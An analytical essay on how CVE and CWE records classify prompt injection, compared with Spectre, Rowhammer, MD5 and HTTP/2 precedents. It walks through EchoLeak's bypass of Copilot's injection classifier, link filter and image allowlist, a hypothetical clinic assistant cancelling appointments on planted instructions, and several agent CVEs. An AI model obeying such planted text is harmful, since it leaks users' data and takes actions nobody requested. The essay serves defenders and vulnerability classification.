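In practice, "fixed" has mostly meant that someone changed the software. *CVE-2017-5753*, from the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, marks versions of the Linux kernel as fixed. The CVE record gives Intel as the supplier but "Most Modern Operating Systems" as the product. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists individual Intel chips instead. A scanner that checks the kernel version will close its ticket even though the processor still predicts as before. Linux can also list the known bugs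 of the processor it runs on, and "spectre_v1", its name for this flaw, stays on that list whatever updates the administrator installs.

As researchers found other ways to exploit early execution, CNAs issued more IDs. CVE-2018-3639, for example, covers processors that wrongly predict that a memory read does not depend on an earlier write. MITRE reproduces a list of twelve bugs that Linux reports for one processor. Three correspond to the IDs of January 2018, and most of the others are later, related variants. With each new variant, administrators had another ID to check and often another mitigation to install, even on machines where they had already dealt with Spectre.

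CWE took longer to describe what the variants had in common. Scott Constable of Intel submitted CWE-1420 in September 2023, with contributions from people at AMD, Arm and other companies, and MITRE published it in February 2024, six years after Spectre became public. A narrower entry, which Radical Notion's *CWE-1342* reproduces, already covered processors that fail to clear leftover data after early execution goes wrong, but CWE-1420 covers the whole family. The entries under it include CWE-1421, for data exposed in structures that programs share inside the processor, CWE-1422, for data that the processor forwards incorrectly, and CWE-1423, for shared predictors.

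The entry rates eleven mitigations, only two of them "High". One is to run untrusted code in a separate process, which leaves it less data to read. The other is for the hardware designer to document the behaviour so that users know the consequences and the available defences. Neither stops the processor from running instructions early. Hiding the traces this leaves has also proved difficult. An experimental design called InvisiSpec hid them in the cache, but attackers can also infer data from competition for other parts of the processor.

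Even with these entries available, the May 2026 version of CVE-2017-5753 lists its weakness type as CWE-203, "Observable Discrepancy". That type describes how the data leaks, through measurable differences in timing, but not why the processor accessed it. Anyone who searches CVE records for CWE-1420 and the entries under it will miss this one, the best-known case in the family.

### Rowhammer

Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges in closely packed rows. An attacker who reads the same rows over and over can flip bits in neighbouring rows that the attacker has no permission to change. Manufacturers have built defences into their chips, but researchers have repeatedly found ways past them.

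CNAs have issued new IDs as these defences failed. TRRespass (2020) and Blacksmith (2021) bypassed the protection in DDR4 memory, and each has an ID. DDR5 memory came with stronger protection. The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025) reports that researchers from ETH Zürich and Google defeated it in chips from the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. Their attack, Phoenix (CVE-2025-6202), also worked despite the chips' built-in error correction.

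A memory module has no software version to check, so the CVE record identifies affected modules by production date. GCVE (2025) lists SK Hynix DDR5 modules produced from January 2021 until December 2024. The end date does not show that modules made in 2025 are safe, because the description mentions no repair and the range may end with the newest module the researchers tested. The owner of an older module cannot install an update that takes it out of the range.

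INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025) gives a score of 7.1, in the "High" band, under CVSS 4.0. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, most of the severity comes from harm to systems that depend on the memory. The scorer expected serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability in those systems, but only harm to integrity in the memory itself. This seems a sensible way to score a flaw whose direct effect is one wrong bit. The score is not directly comparable with Spectre's, which comes from an older version of CVSS.

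The weakness type is much less convincing. The record lists CWE-404, "Improper Resource Shutdown or Release", which normally describes a program that fails to close a file or release memory and has little to do with electrical interference between rows. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre assigned the ID. OpenCVE shows NVD's status for the record as "Deferred", so NVD seems unlikely to correct the weakness type soon.

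Giving an ID to each defeated defence seems to conflict with rule 4.1.6, under which CNAs should not treat getting past an imperfect defence as a vulnerability. However, CVE-2025-6202 describes the attacker's ability to flip bits, which is a harm in its own right, like the leak from a planted email that gets past a filter. Rowhammer's IDs have come a year or more apart, because each attack took a research team and a supply of memory modules. Numbering prompt injections in this way would produce far more IDs, because anyone can look for new phrasings that get past a filter.

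### MD5

A hash function such as MD5 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software that checks digital signatures relies on nobody being able to make two files with the same fingerprint, but researchers learned to make such pairs, called collisions. In December 2008 a team used one to create a false certificate authority, which could have vouched for the identity of any website.

MITRE gave the whole MD5 algorithm one ID, CVE-2004-2761, on 5 January 2009. The ID contains 2004 because its year can be the year of first disclosure, which MITRE's *CVE-2004-2761* puts at August 2004. MITRE entered "n/a" for the supplier, product, version and weakness type. The current rules require a record to identify at least one affected product, so a CNA creating the record today could not leave all four fields blank. INCIBE's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) lists two "products", MD5 and the X.509 certificate,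 and gives the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, as the supplier of both.

The score for CVE-2004-2761, the entry for MD5, has nearly doubled, although MD5 has not changed. INCIBE's page gives 5.0 ("Medium") under CVSS 2.0. OpenCVE's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) records an update on 28 May 2026 that added a score of 9.8 ("Critical") under CVSS 3.1 and the weakness type CWE-328, for weak hashes. NVD had previously used CWE-310, a general label for cryptographic problems. CIRCL's *CVE-2004-2761 (GCVE-0-2004-2761)* (2009), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, lists CISA as the source of another assessment in the same update, so the new score probably comes from CISA too.

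A score of 9.8 looks too high. It assumes that any attacker on the network can cause a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with no special conditions. A forged certificate lets an attacker impersonate a website, which is serious, but it does not by itself take the website offline. NVD's *CVE-2004-2761 Detail* includes a note on mitigating factors from the time of the attack. Certificates that companies already held were not at risk, and most enterprise certificates did not use MD5. The May 2026 update also lists exploitation as "none". A hospital that sorts its vulnerability list by score would still have seen this old record, which has no patch, jump to the top.

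The remedy was to stop using MD5. According to the note on NVD's page, certificate authorities were quickly replacing it with another hash function, SHA-1, and one of them, RapidSSL, had switched by 31 December 2008, which was before the ID existed. Collisions were later found in SHA-1 too, so it also had to be replaced.

Linux distributors disagreed on whether they had anything to fix. Debian's *CVE-2004-2761* calls the issue a "General MD5 weakness" that does not need tracking by package. Ubuntu's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) marks particular versions of NSS, a library that browsers use to check certificates, as fixed. Both positions are defensible, because a new version of NSS can treat suspect certificates differently but cannot make MD5 resistant to collisions. An administrator who saw "fixed" on Ubuntu's page would still have had to find out which other programs on the network used MD5.

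New problems with weak hashes got new IDs. In rule 4.1.13, the CVE Program mentions CVE-2020-5229 alongside the MD5 record as another case where greater computing power made an algorithm insecure. MD5 collisions were found in a widely used network protocol 20 years after the date in the original MD5 record.

### Blast-RADIUS and HTTP/2 Rapid Reset

Network devices use the RADIUS protocol to ask a central server whether to let a user in. An attacker between the two can forge the MD5-based check on the server's reply and turn a refusal into an acceptance, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-3596 Detail*. The attack is called Blast-RADIUS, and products that use the protocol share the ID CVE-2024-3596.

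HTTP/2 Rapid Reset (CVE-2023-44487) is a way of overloading web servers. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection and cancel any of them. Attackers who keep sending requests and immediately cancelling them can exhaust the server's resources while using few of their own. Attackers did this from August to October 2023.

As with MD5, MITRE left the product field of the Rapid Reset record at "n/a". In an addition to MITRE's *CVE-2023-44487* (2023), CISA listed the product as HTTP version 2.0 and the supplier as the IETF. CISA scored the flaw 7.5 and classed it as uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). It added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 10 October 2023, the day the record came out. Read literally, CISA's entry means that the fixed version would be a new version of HTTP.

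Many suppliers changed their own servers and libraries, and MITRE's record links to separate fixes for Tomcat, Netty, nghttp2 and many other pieces of software. CVEFeed's *Known Exploited Vulnerability* reproduces the note on the KEV listing, in which CISA tells defenders to ask each supplier about patches. The shared ID gave everyone a common name for the attack while it was still going on, but the clinic still has to check whether CVE-2023-44487 is fixed in each product it owns that uses HTTP/2.

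It is also doubtful that either flaw would get a single ID under the current rules. MITRE's references include statements that the load balancer HAProxy and the software library hyper were not affected by Rapid Reset. If some software could use HTTP/2 without being vulnerable, there was a secure way to use it, and rule 4.2.14 would require a separate ID for each known vulnerable implementation. RADIUS had a secure option too. In *CVE-2024-3596*, Coopersmith (2024) passed on a CERT/CC note that forgery is possible only where a device does not require or enforce an extra check called Message-Authenticator. The RADIUS record appeared in July 2024, two months after the date on the rewritten rules, so the CNA may still have been using the previous version.

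INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3596* (2024) gives Blast-RADIUS a score of 9.0 and lists several affected products, including FreeRADIUS server versions before 3.0.27, a version number that a scanner can use. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3596* recommends a larger change, moving RADIUS from the older UDP and TCP connections to an encrypted one. One defender may therefore count the flaw as fixed after an upgrade, while another will not until the whole network has changed how it carries RADIUS. CVE Find's *CVE-2024-3596* (2024) classifies the weakness as CWE-354, which covers software that checks data integrity improperly. That describes the symptom fairly, but software that performed the MD5 check exactly as the protocol specified was also vulnerable.

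The shared ID for Rapid Reset also did not prevent additional ones. A Linux security update in GCVE's *alsa-2023:5721* (2023) lists two IDs for the attack in the Go programming language, the shared one and CVE-2023-39325, which covers Go's own HTTP/2 code. A count of the vulnerabilities in that update therefore includes the same attack twice. A researcher testing the Apache web server against Rapid Reset also noticed that it was slow to release memory after cancelled requests. That bug received its own ID, CVE-2023-45802, and GCVE lists version 2.4.58 as the fix.

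### The patterns, and where prompt injection fits

| What gets an ID | Precedents | Base score | What "fixed" meant | What happened with a new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specification | MD5, HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, Blast-RADIUS | MD5: 5.0, then 9.8; Rapid Reset: 7.5; Blast-RADIUS: 9.0 | People replaced the algorithm, or each supplier changed its own product | It got a new ID, for another protocol or a single product |
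| Each variant | Spectre and Meltdown | 5.6 for each Spectre variant | Software blocked one kind of leak | It got a new ID |
| Each defeated defence | Rowhammer | 7.1 for the DDR5 attack | Existing modules had no complete repair | It got a new ID when another defence failed |
| Each product | Go's HTTP/2 code, the Apache memory bug | Varies by product | The supplier released a new version | It gets a new ID if it is Independently Fixable |

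The CVE IDs for prompt injection follow the last pattern, with one for each product, as with the bugs in Cursor and Codex CLI. The suppliers could fix these bugs without waiting for a better model, much as Go's developers could protect their HTTP/2 code without waiting for a new protocol. If a supplier's fixes keep failing and it takes a new ID each time, its records will start to resemble Rowhammer's, with one ID for each defeated defence.

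Giving each product its own CVE ID gives an administrator a version to install, which the MD5 record never did, but it doesn't provide a common name as Rapid Reset's shared ID did. A defender can't tell from the IDs for Cursor and Codex CLI that the two products share a weakness, so the CWE entry in each record has to show it. CWE had no entry covering the whole Spectre family until 2024, and CISA's update two years later still did not use it.

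## The CWE entry for prompt injection

A defender could use CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", to see that two products share this weakness. MITRE describes the weakness as a product building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives. The entry lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate term. MITRE calls the term attack-oriented and applies it to any modification of a prompt, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". Some prompt injections therefore belong under other entries, and a CNA has to decide which ones.

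### From the first proposal to CWE 5.0

On 27 March 2023, a contributor with the username Manjesh24 submitted the first proposal for an entry on prompt injection to the repository where CWE collects proposals from the public. Another contributor, JosephTLucas, submitted one that August. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian made the main submission on 21 June 2024, and CWE's own AI Working Group, which is separate from the CVE Program's, commented on it over several meetings. MITRE published the entry in CWE 4.16 on 19 November 2024. *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* lists it as the only new weakness in that release. CWE published the entry about 20 months after the first proposal, whereas it took six years to describe the Spectre family.

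MITRE has made only modest edits since then. It updated the references in September 2025. In December it revised the list of real CVE records that illustrate the weakness and the note on whether the weakness arises by itself or from another one (it can do either). In April 2026, with the release of CWE 4.20, MITRE added the entry to *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a new "view", or themed selection of existing entries. Only four of the view's 17 weaknesses are specific to AI. The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses, such as missing authorisation checks, that also occur in AI products.

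CWE 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes it as mainly a restructuring of the catalogue's data, along with 16 new weaknesses. For CWE-1427, MITRE's change report lists a substantive change only in the demonstrative examples, without describing the new content. The description, parent entry and mapping note are unchanged from version 4.20.

The change report omits two smaller differences. The 5.0 entry credits the two contributors from 2023, whom the previous version left out. It also labels some of its notes with stages in the life of an AI product, so the note about training that ignores hostile input is now labelled "AI: Training". That label is useful to a supplier that rents its model from a developer, because it identifies a cause that only the developer can address. The change report records no change to the group of four weaknesses that MITRE treats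 as specific to AI, so none of the 16 new weaknesses joined it.

### Neutralising a command and neutralising a sentence

MITRE places CWE-1427 directly under CWE-77, the entry for command injection. CWE-77 covers products that build a command from outside input and fail to neutralise "special elements" that could change the command. It is a Class, an abstract kind of entry. CWE-1427 is a Base entry, specific enough to come with methods of detection and prevention, and MITRE prefers this level for labelling vulnerabilities. Given this placement, readers might reasonably expect the remedies for command injection to work for prompt injection too.

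CWE uses "neutralization" broadly, for any way of making input safe before another component acts on it, including rejecting it. With SQL and shell commands, a program can also accept hostile input and make it harmless. In SQL, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so the name O'Brien would break a carelessly built query. If the program doubles the apostrophe, the database reads it as part of the name. A semicolon separates two commands in a Unix shell, but between single quotation marks it is an ordinary character.

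Escaping of this kind relies on a published grammar that gives special roles to a short list of characters, and on a parser that applies the grammar the same way every time. It also relies on the database only having to store the name or compare it with others, without processing the name's meaning.

Prompts do have one kind of special element: the reserved markers that chat models use to separate the system prompt from the user's turn. An attacker who can write such a marker into an email may be able to forge a turn. Ordinary code can strip the markers out, because the model's developer has a complete list of them. In the entry, MITRE similarly advises developers to keep markup tags and other syntax specific to language models out of the input. Removing these elements fully neutralises them and is worth doing, but an attacker can still write instructions in ordinary language.

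Free text has no equivalent of SQL's doubled apostrophe, because an email assistant has to interpret the email to be useful. Deleting every instruction before the model sees the text would remove "please send the contract by Friday", which the user needs to know about. It would also miss "contracts for this client normally go to the address below", which is phrased as a statement but may influence the model just as much. Putting the whole email in quotation marks helps only to the extent that the model tends not to follow quoted instructions. Encoding the email in an unusual form might make attacks fail more often, but a model that can decode the text well enough to summarise it can also decode a planted instruction.

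The names MITRE chose reflect this difference. CWE-77 and the entries for SQL and shell commands all have "special elements" in their names, while CWE-1427 has only "input". The longer description of CWE-1427 mentions both malicious instructions in plain language and tricks with special characters or tags. Only the tricks clearly match the definition of CWE-77, so CWE-77 is a rather loose fit as the parent entry.

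The placement is defensible. In a note on the AI view, MITRE argues that the distinction between "control" and "data" matters less to CWE than AI specialists tend to think. CWE mostly describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. On this view, a prompt is a command to the chatbot and outside input changes that command, so the weakness does resemble CWE-77. This is a good argument about where to classify the weakness, but it doesn't address whether developers can escape the input.

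The vocabulary has misled at least one supplier. *CWE-1427*, by the code-scanning company Corgea, offers a fix that escapes HTML characters such as angle brackets in the user's text before adding it to a prompt. Corgea claims that the model then treats the input purely as data. Escaping angle brackets may stop somebody from forging a tag, but an instruction in plain words contains none and reaches the model unchanged. HTML escaping belongs where the product displays the model's answer in a web page.

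### Mitigations rated "High", and two different repairs

MITRE acknowledges in the entry that a model often has no way to tell which language in a prompt is malicious. Yet the first mitigation, which MITRE rates "High" for effectiveness, is to sanitise any input a user can control, so that it contains no "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters", and to identify that input as untrusted. MITRE printed this mitigation twice in the 4.20 list, with the same rating. Building prompts that separate the user's input from the developer's instructions is rated "Moderate". Training the model to disregard hostile input, monitoring its output with external components and fine-tuning it have no rating. The change report for 5.0 lists no change to the mitigations.

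The "High" rating makes sense if "characters" is meant literally, since code can remove every reserved marker and reject anything else where a date is expected. For a product that accepts free text, the rating seems inconsistent with the description, and it conflicts with OpenAI's view that filters for hostile input usually miss fully developed attacks. A developer who skims the entry for the highest-rated mitigation could easily build an input filter and assume that is enough.

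The list also omits the measures that best protect an agent's users, such as limiting which tools a model can use and checking permissions before an action runs. The closest measure it includes is monitoring the output with external components. MITRE's D3FEND, a separate catalogue of defensive techniques, lists none for CWE-1427.

Some of MITRE's advice on testing is better. It recommends running the same test several times, because a model's answers vary, and testing again whenever the product gets a new model or the model's weights change. Neither precaution is necessary for a repaired SQL query. A product that uses a rented model could pass every test in March and fail the same tests in April, with no change to its own code, because the model's developer had released an update.

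Two worked examples accompanied this advice until CWE 5.0. In version 4.19.1, MITRE's *CWE-1427* included the tool that produced pirate verse and gave a check on the input's format as the fix. The same method works for appointment numbers, dates or menu choices. Text that passes such a check can't contain an instruction, and changing the model doesn't weaken the check.

The other example was an agent that tells jokes. Its system prompt contained a secret token, and a user who asked about the secret got the token along with a joke. MITRE's fix added instructions to the system prompt to refuse any request that mentioned the token and to reveal nothing about it. According to MITRE, this "significantly mitigated" the risk, but confirming that the behaviour was gone would require thorough testing and continuous monitoring.

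MITRE's text describes the repair only as adding instructions, but the corrected code also omits the line containing the token. An agent running exactly that code couldn't reveal the token, because it wouldn't have it. As a further step, MITRE recommends keeping secrets out of the system prompt altogether, which fully repairs this particular harm.

Extra instructions in a system prompt can still be worthwhile where an occasional failure is tolerable, for instance to keep an agent's jokes clean. They can also serve as one layer of defense among several. They protect secrets poorly, because an attacker can rephrase the question as often as the product allows and needs to succeed only once.

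In both examples, the person using the product injected the prompt directly. For nearly two years, therefore, a developer building an agent that reads email or web pages could not find a worked fix for indirect injection in the entry, although its references included a 2023 paper on the subject by Kai Greshake and colleagues.

### Whether indirect injection belongs in the entry

CNAs can find further guidance in the mapping note. MITRE allows them to use CWE-1427 for real vulnerabilities but asks them to make sure that the problem is improper neutralisation while the product generates a prompt. A different entry might be needed, it warns, if the core concern is any of these:

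- sensitive information that somebody inadvertently put in the prompt
- a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection"
- jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules

By this standard, the joke-telling agent was a doubtful example of CWE-1427, because its developer's main mistake was to put a token in the prompt. Excluding jailbreaking is easier to defend, because a user who talks a chatbot into producing forbidden content has found a gap in the model's training, and the supplier may have assembled the prompt correctly.

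The warning about third-party sources matters more, because indirect injection is the main danger for agents. The entry's longer description seems to cover such attacks. In it, MITRE notes that many products draw on outside sources such as Wikipedia, and advises treating any source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious. A CNA that relies on this description would probably use CWE-1427 for an email containing planted instructions, but one that follows the mapping note might look for a different CWE.

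The words "should not have been trusted" offer a way to divide the cases. A GCVE record describes a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a programming environment with AI features. When a user opened a malicious repository, template files inside it could replace the AI's system instructions. An unfamiliar repository doesn't need that power, so the mistake was to accept instructions from it at all. An email assistant is meant to read messages from strangers, so its supplier was right to accept the source, and any mistake lies in how the product handled the text afterwards. On this reading, the planted email belongs under CWE-1427, and the repository's template files belong at least partly under another entry. The note doesn't state this explicitly, however, and its "might" and "may" permit other readings.

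A CNA can avoid the choice by listing more than one weakness type. The Theia record lists CWE-1427 alongside CWE-829, which covers functionality that a product includes from an untrusted source. The record for an agent called DeepSeek-Reasonix lists CWE-1427 with CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data together with trusted data. That record links to an account of an injection through a file of instructions for agents. A record for OpsTree REMS, where the attacker types directly into a chat assistant, lists only CWE-1427. Three records do not establish a pattern, but listing both types looks like the best practice. If a CNA files an indirect injection only under CWE-349, anyone who searches for CWE-1427 will miss it, just as a search for the Spectre family misses the original Spectre record.

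CWE 5.0 introduced a relationship called "Overlaps" for entries that partly cover the same ground. It seems to suit CWE-1427 and CWE-349, but the change report lists no new relationship for CWE-1427. The underlying difficulty is distinguishing common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. MITRE wrote in April 2026 that this was still hard after many discussions in the working group.

### Other entries a CNA can choose

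Several other entries can describe part of a prompt injection, and each suggests a different repair. The repairs below are inferred from the entries' definitions, not taken from MITRE's lists of mitigations.

| Entry | The mistake | The repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-74 | Passing special elements to another component | Neutralise them in whatever way suits that component |
| CWE-77 | Building a command from outside input | Escape special elements, or keep the input separate from the command |
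| CWE-94 | Building program code from outside input | Don't run the code, or confine it |
| CWE-250 | Running with more privileges than the task needs | Remove the extra privileges |
| CWE-349 | Accepting untrusted data together with trusted data | Separate data by origin |
| CWE-862 | Performing an action without an authorisation check | Add the check |
| CWE-1426 | Using a generative model's output without adequate validation | Check the output before acting on it |
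| CWE-1434 | Choosing model settings that produce too many errors | Change the settings |

CWE-74 is the weakest choice. It covers injection into almost any downstream component, so a defender learns very little from it. In a 2026 podcast, MITRE staff called the use of overly broad entries a common mistake in CVE records. CWE-77 has much the same drawback when the only "command" is a prompt. As of CWE 5.0, neither entry has "injection" in its name, because MITRE removed the nicknames "Injection" from CWE-74 and "Command Injection" from CWE-77. It also removed "Code Injection" from CWE-94. A CNA that used to search the names for "injection" may now have to read the definitions, which would probably improve its choice of entry.

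CWE-94 is more useful, usually for describing the second step in an attack. MITRE gives the example of a library that asked a model to write code for charts and then ran that code (CVE-2024-5565). Prompt injection changed the code, so MITRE records a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94. A supplier can prevent the harm by stopping either step. It has no sure way to stop the model from writing hostile code, but it can stop running the code or run it where it can do no damage. A record that listed only CWE-1427 would omit the weakness that is easier to address.

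CWE-1426 is probably the alternative that most deserves wider use. Its definition assumes that nobody can directly control a generative model's output, and places the mistake in the software that failed to check it. This fits the advice to expect some injections to succeed and to limit what they can do. CWE-250 and CWE-862 also fit this advice when a product gives a model too much power, and MITRE lists "Excessive Agency", a term from AI security, as another name for CWE-250. MITRE's work on CWE-1426 is evidently unfinished, since CWE 5.0 added or revised the entry's notes on research gaps and maintenance.

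CWE-1434, which MITRE added in September 2025, is the newest of the four AI-specific entries. It covers settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. It would rarely be the right label for a prompt injection, because a planted instruction can succeed at any temperature, and a less random model may follow it more consistently.

To see how much the label can matter, suppose a clinic has an AI assistant that reads referral letters and updates the appointment book when a receptionist asks. One letter contains a sentence in white text telling the assistant to cancel every appointment on Tuesday. When the receptionist asks it to book the new patient, the assistant makes the booking and then cancels Tuesday's appointments.

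If the supplier treats this as CWE-1427, it rewrites the prompt to mark the letter as untrusted and to tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. The attack then works less often. To measure the reduction, a tester has to try many letters many times, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

Under CWE-349, the mistake is mixing a stranger's letter with the receptionist's request as if both had the same authority. The supplier might split the work between two models. The first reads the letter, has no access to the appointment book, and fills in a form with the patient's number, the medical specialty and the urgency. The second receives only the form and the receptionist's request. If ordinary code restricts every field to a fixed format, the sentence about Tuesday cannot get through, but adding a free-text field for "other notes" would let it through again.

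A supplier that chooses CWE-1426 can check the model's proposed actions instead of changing the prompt. The receptionist asked for one booking, so the software refuses any cancellation or sends it to a person for approval. This protects Tuesday's appointments however the letter is worded, and a tester can largely confirm it by reading the code. A letter could still persuade the assistant to give its patient an undeservedly early slot, because that is also a booking. The form has the same gap, since the letter's author can influence what the first model enters in the urgency field.

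Each entry accurately describes what went wrong at the clinic, and a CNA could list all three in the CVE record. If the record lists only CWE-1427 and a fixed version number, the clinic can't tell which repair it has installed. If the repair was the rewritten prompt, another letter might still clear Tuesday's appointments.

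## What CVE records for prompt-injectable products say was fixed

Most real CVE records for products that use language models, like the record for the clinic's imaginary assistant, give a harm and a version number but don't describe what the fix changed. A reader can often infer the change from the flaw, because a missing approval step and a badly built prompt need different repairs. The record for EchoLeak, the best-known case, doesn't even have a version number.

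### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches their mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and passes what it finds to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that anyone who could email the employee could use this process to steal data. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated.

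The attack closely resembles the image leak in the hypothetical email assistant. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker's email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it for a wide range of questions. The model then read the email alongside internal documents and followed the email's instruction to put the most sensitive information available into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker without a click from the employee.

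Microsoft had expected attacks like this, and the email had to get past several defences. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing a link. The page that displayed the answers could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from any address on request. Copilot normally named its sources, so the researchers included an instruction not to mention the email.

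The link filter and the list of approved addresses are ordinary software, so Microsoft could fix both completely. The classifier and the naming of sources depend on how a model interprets text, so better training can only make them fail less often. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack, but Microsoft gave EchoLeak a single CVE ID. This fits the rule on interdependent conditions, because blocking any necessary step would have stopped the attack.

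Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was on the "(very) high side", partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers in May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

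Microsoft told Goldman only that it had updated its products to mitigate the issue and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral give slightly more detail, some of it second-hand. They write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from drawing on outside messages in certain contexts. The first change makes it harder for a planted email to get data out, and the second keeps some outside text away from the model. But the model could still follow an instruction in any outside text it reads.

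This fits the company's general advice. Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences against indirect injection. Microsoft also advises organisations that build agents to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would need either a model that better separates instructions from data or mandatory controls in the applications around it.

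### What a customer could do with the EchoLeak record

The CVE record contains almost none of this. In the copy at GCVE (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft chose CWE-74, the broad entry for injection, so a search for CWE-1427 doesn't find this well-known prompt injection. The only signs of a repair are a "patch" tag on the link to Microsoft's advisory and a code in the CVSS data that means "official fix".

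The record has a dash in place of a version number, with the status "affected". It also has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, meaning that customers have no installed copy to update. The record was last updated in November 2026, about 18 months after the repair, and still has no entry marking Copilot as no longer affected. A scanner that ignored the tag could therefore report Copilot as vulnerable indefinitely.

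According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published the notice only for transparency, and customers did not need to act. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack and thought it very likely that any organisation using Copilot had been at risk.

A customer could still use the record as a reason to check whether they had been attacked, or to reduce the amount of data that Copilot can read. To check for an attack, the customer would need to know when the flaw appeared and when Microsoft removed it, but the record gives only the date of disclosure. The 2026 rules allow CNAs to identify affected products by date, so Microsoft could now add the date it removed the flaw, and the customer could compare that date with the period their mail and network logs cover.

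### The same harm by other routes

Similar attacks on Copilot came before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and disclosed to Microsoft. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The user had to click the link to send the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim found EchoLeak.

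*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the next one, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise version. The chain could expose email, meeting details and one-time login codes. The Next Web reports that Varonis combined three bugs and that Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. This time the attacker's instructions were in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the user had to click it. Copilot treated the text in the link as an instruction, searched the data the user could access and put the results into outgoing requests.

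Microsoft repaired SearchLeak on its own servers too. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to watch for unusual connections to Bing's image service, so the data probably left that way. In 2025, Ravia published the list of approved image addresses, which had nearly 30 entries, including Bing. Aim had found that two services on the list, SharePoint and Teams, would forward a request to an attacker's server. A fix that dealt only with those two would have left Bing available.

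Microsoft describes SearchLeak in almost the same words as EchoLeak. Both repairs probably closed the routes they were meant to close, but any remaining route is useful to an attacker as long as the model follows planted text. Someone who read only the two descriptions could reasonably take them for duplicates or conclude that the first repair had failed.

A supplier with careless programmers might also publish a new SQL injection record every year, but it could end the series by using parameterised queries. The closest equivalent for Copilot would be to stop its answers from causing any automatic request to an outside server, including through Microsoft's own services. That would be a strong defence against this harm, but it would not stop a planted email from making answers false.

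### What the updates changed

The table below compares EchoLeak with eight records that cite MITRE's entry for prompt injection. The assigners include Tenable, VulnCheck and VulDB, which issue CVE IDs for flaws in other suppliers' products. Few of the records state what the update changed, so the last column is mostly inferred from the flaw.

| Product and CVE ID | Published and assigner | Weakness type | Harm | Affected versions and fix | Probable change |
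|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) | June 2025, Microsoft | CWE-74 | Theft of data that Copilot could read | No version; repaired on Microsoft's servers | Closed a route for data to leave |
| Strands Agents Tools (CVE-2026-18733) | August 2026, Amazon | CWE-1427 | Commands run without approval | Before 0.8.0; fixed in 0.8.0 | Repaired an approval check |
| Vibe-Trading (CVE-2026-114107) | October 2026, VulnCheck | CWE-1427 | Commands run with full control of the machine | From 0.1.0; fixed in 0.1.7 | Restricted commands or added approval |
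| DeepSeek-Reasonix (CVE-2026-123653) | November 2026, VulDB | CWE-1427, CWE-349 | Commands run through planted instructions | 2.0 to 2.52.0; fixed in 2.53.0 | Stopped trusting certain files as instructions |
| Vikunja veans (CVE-2026-123498) | November 2026, VulnCheck | CWE-1427 | Agent alters code or runs commands | Before 2.7.1; fixed in 2.7.1 | Separated project text from instructions |
| Millie chat (CVE-2026-4399) | March 2026, INCIBE | CWE-1427 | Forbidden answers; use of the supplier's resources | 3.6.0, listed as both affected and fixed | Strengthened a filter or system prompt |
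| GitLab (CVE-2024-3303) | February 2025, GitLab | CWE-1427 | Theft of a private issue's contents | From 16.0; fixed in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | Unclear |
| Windsurf (CVE-2025-36730) | October 2025, Tenable | CWE-1427 | Agent obeys instructions in a file name | 1.10.7; no fix listed | None recorded |
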